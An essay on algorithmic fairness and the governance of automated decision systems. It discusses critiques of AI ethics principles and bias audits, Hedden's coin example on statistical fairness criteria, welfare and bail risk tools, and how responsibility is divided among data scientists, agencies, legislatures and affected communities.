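Stark, Greene and Hoffmann (2020), in *Critical Perspectives on Governance Mechanisms for AI/ML Systems*, endorse the view that technical tools are "necessary, but entirely insufficient". They are almost as critical of the usual supplements to those tools, such as ethics principles, technical standards and national strategies. In their view, all of these have in practice supported the power of the companies and states that develop AI.

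Stark and colleagues argue that statements of principle typically treat AI as inevitable and responsible design as a job for experts. The public can then discuss how to build a system but not whether to build it. IBM and Microsoft signed the Vatican's 2020 call for ethical AI, which Stark and colleagues take as a sign that the call was partly public relations.

Narayanan gives a more concrete example, hiring software that vendors advertise as having passed bias audits. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors test whether its software can identify good workers. Journalists who tested one video-interview product found that digitally adding glasses or a bookshelf gave the same candidate a much higher score. A tool like this could favour no racial group and still waste applicants' time and demean them.

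An audit can still do good when a company benefits from it, but the benefit is a reason to ask what the audit left out. Stark and colleagues show that principles and standards suit powerful organisations, but offer less evidence that these organisations would have behaved better without them.

Some critics of technical methods prefer alternatives such as bans, democratic control over what public bodies buy, and refusal by workers. In 2018, for example, Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, a military AI contract. Unlike changes to a system's error rates, these alternatives shift who has power over it.

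### What formal work can do for justice

Defenders of technical work can accept most of this criticism. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), by Rediet Abebe and colleagues, describes four ways computing research can support wider reform without replacing it.

Data analysis can *diagnose* a problem by measuring it. Eynon and Gillani report that in 800,000 school reviews by American parents, the language was correlated with test scores but not with how much pupils improved. Nobody could have found this pattern by reading the reviews. Test scores track race and income, so parents who rely on the reviews may be choosing schools partly by who attends them.

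Formal work can also *clarify* a choice, because a computer needs an explicit goal. Amsterdam's officials had to say which kind of wrongful suspicion they wanted to equalise, a question their caseworkers may never have faced. Formal work can also *rebut* false promises about what software can do. In 2017 the US immigration agency ICE wanted software to predict whether visa applicants would contribute to society or commit crimes. More than 50 experts wrote that no computational method could do this reliably, and the agency dropped the plan the following year.

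Finally, it can *draw attention* to an old injustice by showing it in a new form. Narayanan, who is otherwise critical of the field, credits it with turning the idea that algorithms can be biased from a fringe view into a near-consensus within a few years. Public pressure also led Amazon to abandon a CV-screening tool that was biased by gender, and a British police force to change a risk tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.

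*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues, argues that discrimination by an algorithm can be easier to detect than discrimination by a person. A manager who rejects an applicant may hide the reason or not know it, but an investigator with access to a hiring model can check what outcome its developers trained it to predict, then change one fact about the applicant and see whether the result changes. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, adds that a large company is easier to pressure than a crowd of anonymous people, and its software is easier to change.

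The argument is right about what investigators could do, and Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues say it depends on suitable regulation. Barcelona's auditor had no access to the vendor's ranking rules, and New York's applicants often cannot tell whether a model assessed them. Under those conditions, an algorithm may be harder to question than a manager.

Algorithms might also make better decisions. In a simulation of American bail decisions that Narayanan describes, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. Society should welcome such an improvement if courts could achieve it in practice.

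But the simulation did not show how much risk justifies detention. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson studied that question by asking people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Respondents considered jail so harmful that, by the researchers' estimate, no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to detain. Critics of risk scores can therefore cite quantitative evidence too. However, a survey cannot settle whether the state should base someone's liberty on this kind of trade-off.

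### Are the statistical criteria about fairness at all?

The philosopher Brian Hedden doubts that most fairness criteria measure fairness. To show how the criteria can fail, Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) describes people in two rooms, each holding a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the number on each label as that person's score and predicts heads if it is above one half.

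| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| **Coins** | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
| **Base rate (heads)** | 50% | 50% |
| **Selection rate (predicted heads)** | 60% | 50% |
| **True positive rate** | 90% | 60% |
| **False positive rate** | 30% | 40% |
| **Precision** | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm uses the best possible information about every coin, applies one rule to everyone and ignores the rooms. It seems perfectly fair, yet selection rates, error rates and precision all differ between the rooms. These differences do not come from the conflict between criteria that unequal base rates cause, because the rooms have the same base rate. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require any of these measures to be equal across groups. Calibration within groups is the only one of the usual criteria that the example does not show to be unnecessary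 for fairness.

Eleonora Viganò and colleagues replied in *People Are Not Coins* (2022) that the label on a coin describes that coin, whereas a defendant's risk score comes from the records of other people who resemble the defendant. Judging someone by what others have done needs a special justification, and equal error rates might be part of it. Benjamin Eva proposed another criterion in 2022, under which the difference between two groups' average scores should match the difference between their base rates. The coin example satisfies it, since both differences are zero.

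The reply by Viganò and colleagues weakens the analogy, but it does not show that fairness requires equal error rates. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook takes a more modest view, that every fairness metric is at best a diagnostic. On this view, unequal error rates are a reason to look for a cause, which might be a bad label, a fault in one group's data, or something as harmless as the mix of coins in a room.

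Hedden's argument is compatible with Green's, because a prediction can be fair in itself while its use makes an unjust society worse. The coin example suggests that fair predictions can fail the usual criteria, and the perfect risk score suggests that a decision can meet most of them and still be unjust.

### Could an agency do without the methods?

Refusing to use a system makes its fairness metrics irrelevant. If a city bans its police from using facial recognition, nobody needs to equalise the software's error rates between groups. But the ban doesn't end the decision if officers make it some other way. After Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it still had to choose which applications to investigate, and its caseworkers had biases of their own. To avoid bias in that choice entirely, it would have had to stop choosing, for instance by investigating nobody or a random sample.

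An agency that provides help can sometimes avoid choosing whom to help by helping more people. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, wider access does more good than better prediction. Suppose a city has £100,000 and each place on a support programme costs £1,000. Without a model, the city can offer 100 places, and half go to people in serious need, so it reaches 50 of them. If it spends £20,000 on a model, it can offer only 80 places, and 60 percent go to people in serious need, so it reaches 48.

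Simple rules may also be accurate enough. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that formulas people can work out by hand were about as accurate as machine learning across a range of tasks. In another study, a model with two inputs almost matched COMPAS, which had access to 137. People can check a short rule against their own records, which makes it easier to prepare an appeal.

Robodebt's rule was simple, yet its victims still struggled to get a fair hearing, so simplicity alone is not enough. The appeals matter at least as much as the rule. A trial in which some offices use a simple rule with well-funded appeals and others use a corrected model would settle the question, but none of the work discussed here includes one.

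An agency has reason to count outcomes by group even if its appeals process is excellent. Suppose it wrongly refuses benefits to 100 people in group A and 100 in group B, and every appeal succeeds. If 60 people appeal in group A and 20 in group B, then 40 people in group A and 80 in group B go without benefits they are owed. The agency would not notice this from its appeals, because all of them succeeded.

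So measurement is necessary wherever an agency still chooses between people. The claim that correction algorithms and feature attributions are also necessary is much less convincing, because an agency with a readable rule may need neither.

### Who is responsible for what

"Social responsibility" is too vague to guide anyone's daily work. It becomes more useful when it is defined as duties that depend on what each person knows and can change.

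Data scientists usually know the most about the label, the missing records and the uncertainty of the results. Their main duty is to explain these in plain terms to whoever makes the decision. Narayanan warns that technologists often end up making value judgements by default, though they may lack the authority to do so and sometimes choose whatever is technically convenient. A data scientist at a welfare agency should therefore present the threshold as a choice, with the number of people harmed at each setting, instead of setting it at one half without telling the decision-maker.

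Sometimes the responsible choice is to refuse to do the work. An employee who refuses alone may lose their job while a colleague finishes the work, which is why the Google protest was collective. Reading a code of ethics had no detectable effect on developers' choices, and individual conscience is a weak safeguard if managers can ignore it.

The employer or agency decides what the system is for and whether to use it, so it should answer for both. Narayanan describes vendors that sell their products as fully automatic and then, when something goes wrong, point to fine print saying that a human must make the final decision. The employer or agency also controls the money for appeals. Its budget for the system must include enough staff to hear them, even though paying those staff may use up much of the saving that made automation attractive.

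Legislatures can prohibit some uses, put the burden of proof on developers and decide who is liable for harm. Digital Government Hub describes a proposal to require developers to search for less discriminatory algorithms, on the grounds that many equally accurate models usually exist. Lawmakers would still have to specify how thorough the search must be.

#### When values conflict

In 2016 journalists found that, in the areas they examined, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen neighbourhoods by cost and efficiency. Almost everyone can see the disparity, but people disagree about how much of the country's past injustice a retailer should have to correct. Narayanan argues that democratic politics should decide such questions, because people can write a fairness formula to support nearly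 any answer.

Machine learning normally needs a goal at the start, but the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials cannot rank their values in advance, and that they learn what they prefer only by choosing between specific policies. Narayanan suggests letting people revise the goal after seeing what different models would do. A city council might compare the numbers of needless investigations and missed cases for three versions of a welfare model, and then vote.

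Democratic politics can also produce unjust results, especially for minorities. Narayanan reports that redistribution is unpopular with the American public and concludes that reformers need to change people's minds. But someone who faces discrimination now should not have to wait for public opinion to improve. Constitutional rights and courts exist partly for that reason. For example, a Dutch court stopped SyRI even though elected politicians had approved it.

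#### What participation can settle

Stark and colleagues want communities affected by AI to have a central part in its design. Eynon and Gillani describe a project that tries this in American school districts, where researchers and local people use machine learning to find new catchment areas that would make schools less segregated. The computer can search far more possible boundaries than people could, and families can say what is wrong with them.

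Participation brings out facts and objections that designers miss, but researchers usually choose whom to invite. Selbst and colleagues warn that the groups researchers already know may come to count as the ones that matter. Cooper and colleagues add that people who helped to design a system may get the blame when it harms them. Being consulted also does not give participants the power to stop a project, as Amsterdam's Participation Council discovered.

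Even a well-run process with real power may end in disagreement. Suppose a new school boundary would let 300 children attend a better school and give 80 others a longer bus ride. The parents of all 380 have a claim to take part, and some will still object after everyone has spoken. The school board then has to vote and explain its decision to the families who lose.
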